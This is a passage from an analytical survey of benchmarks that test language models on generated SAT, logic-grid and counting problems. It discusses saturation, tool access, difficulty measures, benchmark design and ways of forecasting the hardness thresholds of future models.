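Raising a difficulty setting sometimes lowered accuracy and sometimes raised it. Models solved 80% to 90% of 4-by-4 Sudoku grids but fewer than 10% of 9-by-9 grids. But GPT-OSS's accuracy on puzzles where letters stand for digits in a sum rose from 78.0% to 90.4% as the words got longer. Longer words add constraints, which may narrow the possibilities. A designer therefore has to test each setting on models before relying on it.

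### SATBench a year later

SATBench, the set of SAT story puzzles, shows how quickly a benchmark of this kind can saturate. In 2025, Wei and colleagues reported that o4-mini, the best model they tested, answered 89.4% of all puzzles correctly but only 65.0% of the hardest unsatisfiable ones. They saw significant room for improvement.

Newer models score higher overall. On the 200 puzzles that Hong and colleagues used in 2026, Inkling reached 98.4%, Qwen3.8-27B 96.3% and GPT-6 Luna, at medium reasoning effort, 92.3%. Hong and colleagues give no separate score for the hardest unsatisfiable puzzles, but the overall scores limit how low it could be. Inkling failed on 1.65% of its attempts, so if Inkling still scored 65% on those puzzles, they could make up at most 4.7% of the sample (0.0165/0.35). For GPT-6 Luna, the same calculation allows up to 22%, so it may have improved little on them.

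The published puzzles are close to saturation, at least for Inkling and Qwen3.8-27B. Wei and colleagues control difficulty through the number of clauses, so the generator could still produce harder puzzles, but more clauses may not mean more search. The puzzles average 35.8 variables and only 20.6 clauses. A random 3-SAT formula that sparse would almost never be unsatisfiable, so the unsatisfiable puzzles must depend on shorter clauses or built-in contradictions. Wei and colleagues' example of an unsatisfiable formula has four clauses, and unit propagation refutes it without any trial choices.

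### Access to code and solvers

Wei and colleagues did not let models use tools, and Yang and colleagues left tools for later work. Yang and colleagues expect NPPC to stay hard for models with tools, because no known tool solves every NP-complete problem in polynomial time. That argument concerns the worst case, and NPPC's current levels are far from it. At the top level, bandwidth problems have eight points, so a program would have to check at most 8! = 40,320 numberings.

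Tools can also hide differences between models. The BeyondBench leaderboard allows the GPT-5 family to use them, and GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and GPT-5-nano score 83.6%, 81.7% and 82.0% overall. Without tools, the scores of GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini fell by about 17% and 16%, and GPT-5-nano's fell by 44%. Whether these drops are percentage points or relative declines, GPT-5 and GPT-5-nano end up more than 20 points apart.

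When a model is allowed to call a solver, a SAT puzzle mainly tests whether the model can translate the story into a formula. Sun and Meel (2026) train models to do this in *SAT-RL*, giving one point for the right answer and another if the formula sent to the solver is logically equivalent to the original. Current models already translate well. In tests by Hong and colleagues, Qwen3.8-27B wrote a correct structured description of 194 of the 200 SATBench puzzles on its first attempt, and a solver could have answered those 194 from the descriptions alone.

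### Training on the generator

New instances stop a model from memorising answers, but developers can still train it on problems from the same generator. Liu, Li and colleagues did this in *SATURN* (2025), using a program that generates SAT formulas of adjustable size. They trained a model by reinforcement learning on small formulas until its accuracy passed a threshold, then moved to harder ones. Given three attempts at each formula, their 7-billion-parameter model solved 64.2% of formulas harder than any it had trained on, up from 36.1% before training.

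Srivastava and colleagues regard learning a general method from similar problems as real progress, and gains on larger formulas support that view. The training helped much less on mathematics, science and programming tests, where the same model's average score rose from 61.7% to 63.4%. The two gains use different measures, but the contrast is large enough that anyone who judged general reasoning by the rise on SAT would greatly overestimate the improvement. The gains from training on SATQuest were also limited, since they did not reliably extend to new wordings.

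Published puzzles are even more vulnerable to training contamination. Sun and Meel use 1,575 of SATBench's 2,100 puzzles for training and keep 525 for testing. A later model trained on all 2,100 could score well on them even if it handles new formulas poorly.

### Easy formulas and very long prompts

NPPC guarantees that every instance has a solution, which removes the need to solve hard instances in advance. The obvious way to do this for 3-SAT is to pick a hidden assignment and keep only clauses that it satisfies, but those clauses then reveal information about the assignment. There are eight ways to place "not" in a clause on three given variables, and the hidden assignment satisfies seven of them. Each variable's literal is true in four of those seven, so each appearance of a variable matches its hidden value with probability 4/7. In a formula with many clauses per variable, a model or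 program could recover much of the solution by counting how often each variable appears with and without "not".

Problems can also become hard only because they are long. In NPPC's shortest common superstring problem, models must find a short string that contains every string in a list. At level 10, the prompts exceed 50,000 tokens. Claude 3.7 Sonnet still scored above 50%, while every other model fell below 20%. Yang and colleagues attribute this to Claude's handling of long contexts, so the ranking on that problem may reflect long-context ability more than search ability. Output limits can have a similar effect. QwQ-32B often failed on 3-SAT because it reached its 7,500-token limit before giving an answer.

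### Is solver runtime a sound label?

A designer could avoid formulas like NPPC's by labelling each instance with the time a solver takes. Yang and colleagues considered this but rejected it, arguing that solvers search systematically while language models rely on learned patterns. Their caution is supported by Verma's results, in which conflicts did not predict errors on small formulas, and by an experiment that varied one setting at a time.

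*CombEval* (Zhou, Kuželka and colleagues, 2026) generates counting problems, such as how many ways there are to choose a committee under certain rules, and computes the exact answers with a solver called Cofola. It can vary the number of entities, the number of constraints, and how many operations build on one another (the depth of nesting).

| Change | Solver runtime | Models' accuracy |
|---|---|---|
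| More entities | much longer | lower |
| More constraints | much longer | lower |
| Deeper nesting, with no constraints | slightly shorter | lower |

The last row is based on 300 problems at each of four depths, all with ten entities. The solver had no trouble with them because each extra stage adds only one multiplication. For example, choosing seven people out of ten, then four of those seven, and then putting the four in order gives 120 × 35 × 24 = 100,800 outcomes if the choices at every stage count. An extra stage takes a solver almost no time but gives a model another chance to make a mistake. A benchmark that labelled difficulty by solver runtime would put the deepest problems among the easiest, although models got them wrong most often.

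Runtime moved in the expected direction for two of the three settings, but both of those settings also make the problem larger, so size alone could explain the agreement.

Liu and colleagues instead designed a difficulty score for language models. For a formula with n literals per clause, k variables and l clauses, it is

D = log₂ k + 2 log₂ l − n + k/n.

They began training their 7-billion-parameter model on formulas with three literals per clause, five variables and 13 clauses. For such a formula,

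D = 2.32 + 7.40 − 3 + 1.67 = 8.39.

A linear fit of average success against D had an R² of 0.71 for one model and 0.72 for another. Each point is an average over formulas with the same D, so the fit doesn't show how well D predicts success on single formulas. D depends only on n, k and l, so it can't rank formulas of equal size. Both formulas in a matched pair get the same score, as long as the edit doesn't change the number of clauses or their lengths.

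D also keeps rising as clauses are added, and in larger formulas it depends heavily on the number of variables. NPPC's top 3-SAT level, with 80 variables and 80 clauses, has a D of 42.6. A formula with 60 variables and 256 clauses, close to the phase transition, has a lower D of 38.9 but would be much harder for a backtracking solver. No published test shows which of the two is harder for current models, so a designer would have to try both.

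### A design that follows from the evidence

A better benchmark could start with random 3-SAT formulas at four sizes, such as 24, 36, 48 and 60 variables, with the number of clauses fixed at each size. The designer would generate thousands of unsatisfiable formulas per size, count the conflicts that two or more solvers need for each formula, and keep the formulas in the lowest and highest tenths by conflict count. Comparing the two groups at one size would show the effect of solver hardness, and comparing sizes would show the effect of length. Parity formulas on ladders and expanders could form a second set, to check that the result doesn't depend on one generator.

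The designer would match each unsatisfiable formula with a satisfiable one, and a model would get credit for the pair only if it called the first unsatisfiable and gave a working assignment for the second. A model could still search for an assignment, give up, and answer "unsatisfiable" without having shown it. The designer could rule this out for a sample of the formulas by asking, as Arkoudas and Batzoglou did, for a proof that a program can check.

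Each formula would appear in four versions, with renamed variables and shuffled clauses, and one version would be written as a story. The designer would report the average score and the share of formulas that a model solves in all four versions. Zhou and colleagues show why both are useful. DeepSeek-V3.2 solved 80.4% of their problems in the original wording and 79.6% after a rewrite, but only 72.5% in both wordings. GPT-5.5 solved 92.6%, 94.6% and 91.8%, so its successes depended much less on wording.

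A benchmark needs explicit rules on tools and separate rankings for models that work without them and models that may run code. The second group would need different problems, such as long descriptions that are hard to translate into a formula, because any current solver they could run would solve a 60-variable formula almost instantly.

Solver measurements alone can't set the levels, so the designer should also run several models and keep the settings at which they solve between about 20% and 80% of pairs. To avoid tuning the levels to particular competitors, the designer should use models that the benchmark won't rank. As models improve, the designer should add larger sizes but keep some of the old ones. Otherwise, a score of 60% could reflect very different abilities from one year to the next.

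With 25 pairs in each of the eight groups, the random 3-SAT part would have 200 pairs and 1,600 prompts. At 20,000 tokens per response, that is 32 million tokens, or about $140 at the price Yang and colleagues paid for o3-mini. Their full NPPC run with that model cost $522. Pooling the four sizes gives 100 pairs at each level of solver hardness, so the difference between the two levels would have a standard error of up to 7 percentage points. Only gaps of about 14 points or more would be clearly distinguishable from chance. To detect a gap of 5 points, the designer would need about 800 pairs at each level.

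## Forecasts of reasoning limits

To forecast how hard a problem future models will solve, a researcher can reduce each model's results to one number. The researcher tests the model on instances of increasing hardness h and fits a falling curve such as

Acc(h) = 1 / (1 + e^(k(h − h₅₀))),

where k controls how steeply accuracy falls. The number h₅₀ is the half-success threshold, the hardness at which the model succeeds half the time. Repeating this for each new model gives a series of thresholds, and the forecast extends that series.

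Unlike an average score, the half-success threshold doesn't depend on how many easy instances a test contains. It does depend on the measure of hardness, the prompt and the token limit, so these have to stay the same when comparing models. The test also needs instances on both sides of the threshold. If a model solves 90% of the hardest instances, its threshold lies somewhere above the range of hardness the test covers.

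Lin and colleagues grouped their logic-grid puzzles by the number of possible grids, which is enough for a rough example. Interpolating between the groups, using the log-odds of accuracy and the logarithm of the number of grids, gives these thresholds.

| Model | Released | Possible grids at half success |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | about 10³ |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, updated version | October 2024 | about 10^3.5 |
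| o1 | December 2024 | about 10^12 |
| DeepSeek R1 | January 2025 | about 10^10.5 |

A line through GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet would have put the threshold at 10^12 in about seven years. OpenAI released o1 two months later and, unlike the ordinary language models the line described, had trained it to reason at length.

### Exponential progress can look linear

Between GPT-4o and o1, the number of possible grids at the threshold grew by a factor of a billion, but the number of cells to fill grew much less. A puzzle with three houses and four attributes has about 10³ possible grids and 12 cells, while one with five houses and six attributes has about 3 × 10¹² possible grids and 30 cells.

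Formulas behave the same way. Suppose a method needs 2^(n/20) steps for a formula with n variables. A model that can reliably carry out T steps can then handle formulas of up to

n = 20 · log₂ T

variables. Doubling T always adds 20 variables, however large T already is.

The error formula from the theory section offers a possible explanation for T. Under that formula, a model with an error rate of e per step has an even chance of completing about 0.69/e steps without an error. The last column of the table assumes a better method that needs only 2^(n/40) steps.

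| Error rate per step | Steps completed half the time | Variables, 2^(n/20) steps | Variables, 2^(n/40) steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 693 | 189 | 377 |
| 1 in 2,000 | 1,386 | 209 | 417 |
| 1 in 4,000 | 2,772 | 229 | 457 |
| 1 in 8,000 | 5,545 | 249 | 497 |

If the error rate halved every year, the number of reliable steps would grow exponentially, but the size of the formulas would grow by only 20 variables a year. After ten years, the error rate would have fallen by a factor of about 1,000, and the formulas would have gained 200 variables.

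A model can depart from this trend by switching to a better method. At an error rate of 1 in 1,000, switching to the method in the last column would take it from 189 variables to 377. With the old method, the same gain would require halving the error rate more than nine times.

On Verma's parity formulas for expander graphs, the solver Glucose's median conflict count doubled about every six variables between 12 and 60 variables. A model that searched as Glucose does could handle about six more variables each time it doubled the number of steps it could perform reliably. With the same doubling, a model that read off each vertex's charge and added up the charges could handle formulas roughly twice as large. We can't tell from the conflict counts which method a future model will use.

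The threshold also has to be defined the same way throughout a series, because mixing definitions could show progress where there was none. Utsho and colleagues use the point where accuracy falls fastest. On the curve at the start of this section, that point is also the half-success threshold. If errors accumulate, however, accuracy falls fastest at about 37%, which the 2^(n/20) method reaches about 11 variables after the half-success threshold.

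### Handing the search to a solver

A model with access to a solver may not need to search. In *From Natural Language to Exact Cover*, Skaisgiris, Pammer and colleagues (2026) had language models translate logic-grid puzzles into exact cover problems, where the goal is to select options that together cover every required item exactly once. With items a, b and c and options {a, b}, {b, c} and {c}, the answer is {a, b} and {c}. This format suits puzzles in which every house has exactly one drink and one pet.

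A solver then looks for solutions. Each puzzle has only one, so if the solver finds none or several, the translation must be wrong, and the model tries again. A unique solution becomes the answer, although it can still be wrong if the model misread a clue.

With this system, Devstral Small 2, a 24-billion-parameter model, solved 97.9% of the ZebraLogic puzzles. Its accuracy was at least 96.5% in every size group, so there was no 50% accuracy threshold to extrapolate.

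The remaining difficulty is translating the clues for the solver, which takes longer when there are more of them. Skaisgiris and colleagues generated 400 larger puzzles, with up to eight houses and ten attributes. GPT-OSS-20B with the solver solved 94% of the puzzles with 10^18 to 10^30 possible grids and 71% of those with more than 10^30. A forecast for this system should therefore depend more on the length and wording of the clues than on the amount of search.

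### What happened to the limits of early 2025

Lin and colleagues reported in early 2025 that most models struggled with ZebraLogic puzzles that had more than about 10^7 possible grids or caused more than about 20 solver conflicts. The best models now do well on even the largest of these puzzles.

Most later sources give only overall scores, but an overall score is enough to calculate the lowest score a model could have had on the largest puzzles. ZebraLogic has 1,000 puzzles, 200 of which have more than 10^10 possible grids. A model that scores 97.3% fails on 27 puzzles. Even if all 27 were among the largest 200, the model would have solved 86.5% of that group. The table applies this calculation to four models that worked without a solver and gives o1's measured score for comparison.

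| Model | All puzzles | Largest 200 puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| o1 | 81.0% | 42.5% |
| o3-mini, high effort | 91.7% | at least 58.5% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, thinking | 89.5% | at least 47.5% |
| LongCat-Flash-Thinking | 95.5% | at least 77.5% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B Thinking | 97.3% | at least 86.5% |

The Qwen3-30B-A3B score comes from the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), and the last two scores come from the LLM Stats leaderboard. The same leaderboard lists 95.0% for Qwen3-235B-A22B-Instruct-2507, which has no separate thinking mode. The best ordinary model in the original tests scored 36.2%.

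The o3-mini score is from ZebraLogic's official leaderboard, where it was still the highest when Skaisgiris and colleagues checked in June 2026. OpenAI released o3-mini in January 2025, so a forecaster who relied on the leaderboard would have seen no progress for more than 16 months.

The limit of 20 conflicts is harder to check because these later scores don't include conflict counts. Larger puzzles tend to cause more conflicts, so that limit has probably moved as well.

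Token limits make some comparisons with later results unsound. Skaisgiris and colleagues capped output at 4,096 tokens on the original puzzles, and Qwen3-30B-A3B scored 54.2% without a solver. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* gives the same model 89.5% with thinking and 33.2% without. The cap can even reverse the apparent order of difficulty. With the solver, GPT-OSS-20B solved 33.5% of the largest original puzzles under the cap, but when it had 30,720 tokens per call, it solved about 85% of the 400 larger puzzles, each with at least 10^18 possible grids. Without the solver, it scored zero on the larger puzzles because it used up all 30,720 tokens on every one before giving an answer, so that score reflects the token limit as much as the model's reasoning.

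Puzzles with the same number of possible grids can also differ in difficulty. In *MultiZebraLogic* (2025), o3-mini at medium effort solved 42% of puzzles with four houses and five attributes, and 73% of those with five houses and three attributes. It solved 88% of the ZebraLogic group that contains both sizes. The *MultiZebraLogic* puzzles included five red herrings, which are clues that don't help solve the puzzle. *MultiZebraLogic* attributes the whole difference to them, but it estimates that they lower accuracy on the four-by-five puzzles by 15%, give or take 7. That is too little to explain the fall from 88% to 42%, so something else about the puzzles or the prompts probably mattered.

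For 3-SAT, Hazra and colleagues found in early 2025 that most models were right only about 10% of the time near the phase transition, on formulas of up to ten variables. In *Satisfiability Solving with LLMs*, GPT-5 got both verdicts right on 79% of matched pairs with 25 variables. These results don't establish that the limit rose from below ten variables to above 25, because Hazra and colleagues asked for satisfying assignments, GPT-5 was scored on verdicts, and the formulas had different densities. There was also no single limit in early 2025, since R1 was already far ahead of the other models.

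GPT-5's threshold depends on whether unfinished runs count as failures. Its score of 35% at 50 variables excludes unfinished pairs, and interpolating between the two sizes puts the threshold near 42 variables. Only about 20% of the runs finished, so counting unfinished pairs as failures lowers the threshold to at most 34 variables. Both estimates are rough because they rest on only two sizes, but the gap between them is large enough to distort a trend.

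Scores above 96% on SATBench's story puzzles don't settle the matter either, since many of those puzzles need little search.

### Is there one scale of hardness?

A single threshold per model makes sense only if problems have roughly the same order of difficulty for every model. Verma's results don't meet this condition, since Llama 3.3 did better on ladders than on expanders and Llama 4 did better on expanders. Formulas with the same number of clauses can also differ greatly in difficulty. In *Evaluating Robustness of Reasoning Models on Parameterized Logical Problems*, contradiction cycles and free-variable formulas with 50 clauses were the hardest on average, while bridge formulas with 50 clauses were the easiest.

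Item response theory, a method from educational testing, offers a way to check how many scales a set of results needs. Its simplest version gives each model an ability θ and each problem a difficulty b, and estimates both from the pattern of right and wrong answers. The probability of a right answer is

p = σ(θ − b), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)).

A model's ability θ is the difficulty b at which it succeeds half the time. The difficulty scale comes from the models' answers instead of a solver.

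A version with two abilities gives each problem two difficulties:

p = σ(θ₁ − b₁) · σ(θ₂ − b₂).

A model with a 90% chance of meeting one demand and a 20% chance of meeting the other succeeds 18% of the time. Raising the 90% to 99% increases its success rate only to about 20%.

In *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared statistical models that use different numbers of abilities to predict LLMs' answers to 1,040 planning questions. They tested 11 open-weight LLMs from three families under several conditions, such as answering directly and writing out reasoning first. The negative log-likelihood on held-out answers was 0.357 with one ability, 0.325 with two and 0.319 with four. They chose the two-ability model as the best balance between fit and simplicity.

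The paper distinguishes two abilities, operational reasoning and structural enumeration. Operational reasoning covers which actions are possible in a given situation and what those actions change. Structural enumeration covers which situations can ever arise and which facts must hold at some point in every successful plan. Operational reasoning improved with model size and with written reasoning, while structural enumeration stayed nearly flat. In the Qwen3.5 family, the estimated effect of size was 4.34 on operational reasoning and 0.07 on structural enumeration.

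A forecast based on one combined score could be badly wrong here, because the score would rise as larger models learned to answer the operational questions, then level off when the questions left unsolved were mostly structural.

The case for two abilities is good but not overwhelming. A two-ability model predicted 86.1% of held-out answers correctly, compared with 84.7% for a one-ability model. Huang and colleagues also infer that strength in one ability can't make up for weakness in the other, because a version that added the abilities together did little better than the one-ability model. But that version uses only the sum θ₁ + θ₂, which is a single number, so it is the one-ability model in another form. Comparing these models therefore can't test whether one ability compensates for the other.

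They also tried to change structural enumeration directly. The table shows Qwen3.5-27B's accuracy on three kinds of structural question when it reasoned in writing, wrote a program to list the possible situations, or was given a correct list in the prompt.

| Question | Written reasoning | Own program | List supplied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which situations are reachable? | 56.9% | 35.4% | 70.0% |
| Which facts must every plan pass through? | 53.8% | 22.3% | 52.3% |
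| Which actions can ever become possible? | 6.9% | 7.7% | 10.0% |

The supplied list clearly helped only with reachable situations. The programs did badly mostly because the model described the problem incorrectly or listed the wrong situations. When a program produced a correct list, the model always answered correctly. Access to code therefore makes a forecast wrong only if the model can translate the problem into code, as Devstral Small 2 did with logic grids.

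The flat trend is weak evidence of a lasting limit because none of the models had more than 27 billion parameters, and Huang and colleagues acknowledge that larger ones may behave differently.

### Human task time and merged scores

METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities, measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes a skilled person. In 2025 it reported that the length of tasks leading models could complete with 50% success had doubled about every seven months since 2019. If the number of steps a model could carry out reliably doubled at the same rate, a model using the 2^(n/20) method could solve problems with 20 more variables every seven months. Exponential progress on METR's scale would then be linear in the number of variables.

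Human time applies directly to work that people do, such as fixing a bug, and requires no theory of why the task is hard. But measuring it requires people to do the tasks, which becomes expensive when a task takes weeks. Human time can also differ greatly from solver hardness, since a solver may take a fraction of a second on a formula that would take a person hours.

The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research group Epoch AI, combines many benchmarks into one scale, using a form of item response theory that gives each model a single ability score. GPT-5 Pro (October 2025) scores 150, with an interval of 147 to 157, and GPT-5.5 Pro (April 2026) scores 161 (158 to 170).

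In September 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the best score had been rising by about 14 points a year. Starting from GPT-5.5 Pro's score, that rate gives a projection of about 169 for early November. *The Epoch Brief* of November 11, 2026 lists Claude Fable 5.2 at 174, about five points above the projection.

| Scale | What a trend can forecast | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Solver hardness | the hardest generated instance a model will solve half the time under fixed conditions | whether a new method or tool will change the trend |
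| Human task time | how long a task, of the kinds tested, a model will complete half the time | how models will do on other kinds of work |
| Capabilities index | how strong future models will be across many benchmarks | which particular problems they will solve |

An index can continue past the saturation of any one benchmark, but only if its makers keep adding harder ones.

### From puzzles to research

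The best argument for a hardness scale is that it has no built-in upper limit. The largest ZebraLogic puzzle has about 10^17 possible grids, and a generator can produce puzzles with 10^46 or more without anyone writing new questions. A program can check the answers, and a threshold of 60 variables will mean the same thing next year if the generator and the rules stay fixed.

It is less clear whether such a threshold predicts performance on tasks that don't come from the generator. *Satisfiability Solving with LLMs* argues that it should, because scheduling, program analysis and many other tasks contain a SAT problem. If a system translates a task into formulas, solves them and translates the answer back, it can't succeed more often than it solves the formulas.

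That limit applies to the formulas the task produces, which may have far more helpful structure than random ones. A model can also solve the task without translating it into formulas, or pass the formulas to a solver. Poor results on random 3-SAT therefore don't put an upper bound on how well a model can schedule staff or find bugs.

Results from other kinds of reasoning are just as hard to generalize. Arkoudas and Batzoglou note that o4-mini reportedly scored 99.5% on the 2025 AIME, a mathematics competition, slightly ahead of o3. But on one of their proof-writing tasks, o4-mini scored 6% and o3 scored 22%.

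Recent AI proofs show especially clearly how research differs from solving puzzles. In 2026 OpenAI gave a second proof that the random k-SAT transition settles at a fixed density, a conjecture that had stood for more than thirty years. Anthropic and OpenAI also refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis with their new methods for 3-SAT. Worst-case hardness did not put these long proofs out of reach, even though deciding whether a statement has a formal proof of at most a given length is NP-complete in standard systems of logic. A curve fitted to GPT-5's results on 50-variable formulas would not have predicted theorems about formulas of every size.

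Theorem proving can succeed despite worst-case hardness, which limits methods that have to work on every instance. Proving a theorem means proving one statement, and whoever attempts it can choose a promising statement, use earlier results and introduce new concepts that shorten the argument.

Such proofs don't show the difficulty at which a model succeeds half the time in mathematics either. If a model finds one valid proof in a thousand attempts and a checker rejects the other 999, the question is settled, but the model's success rate on an accuracy curve would be 0.1%.
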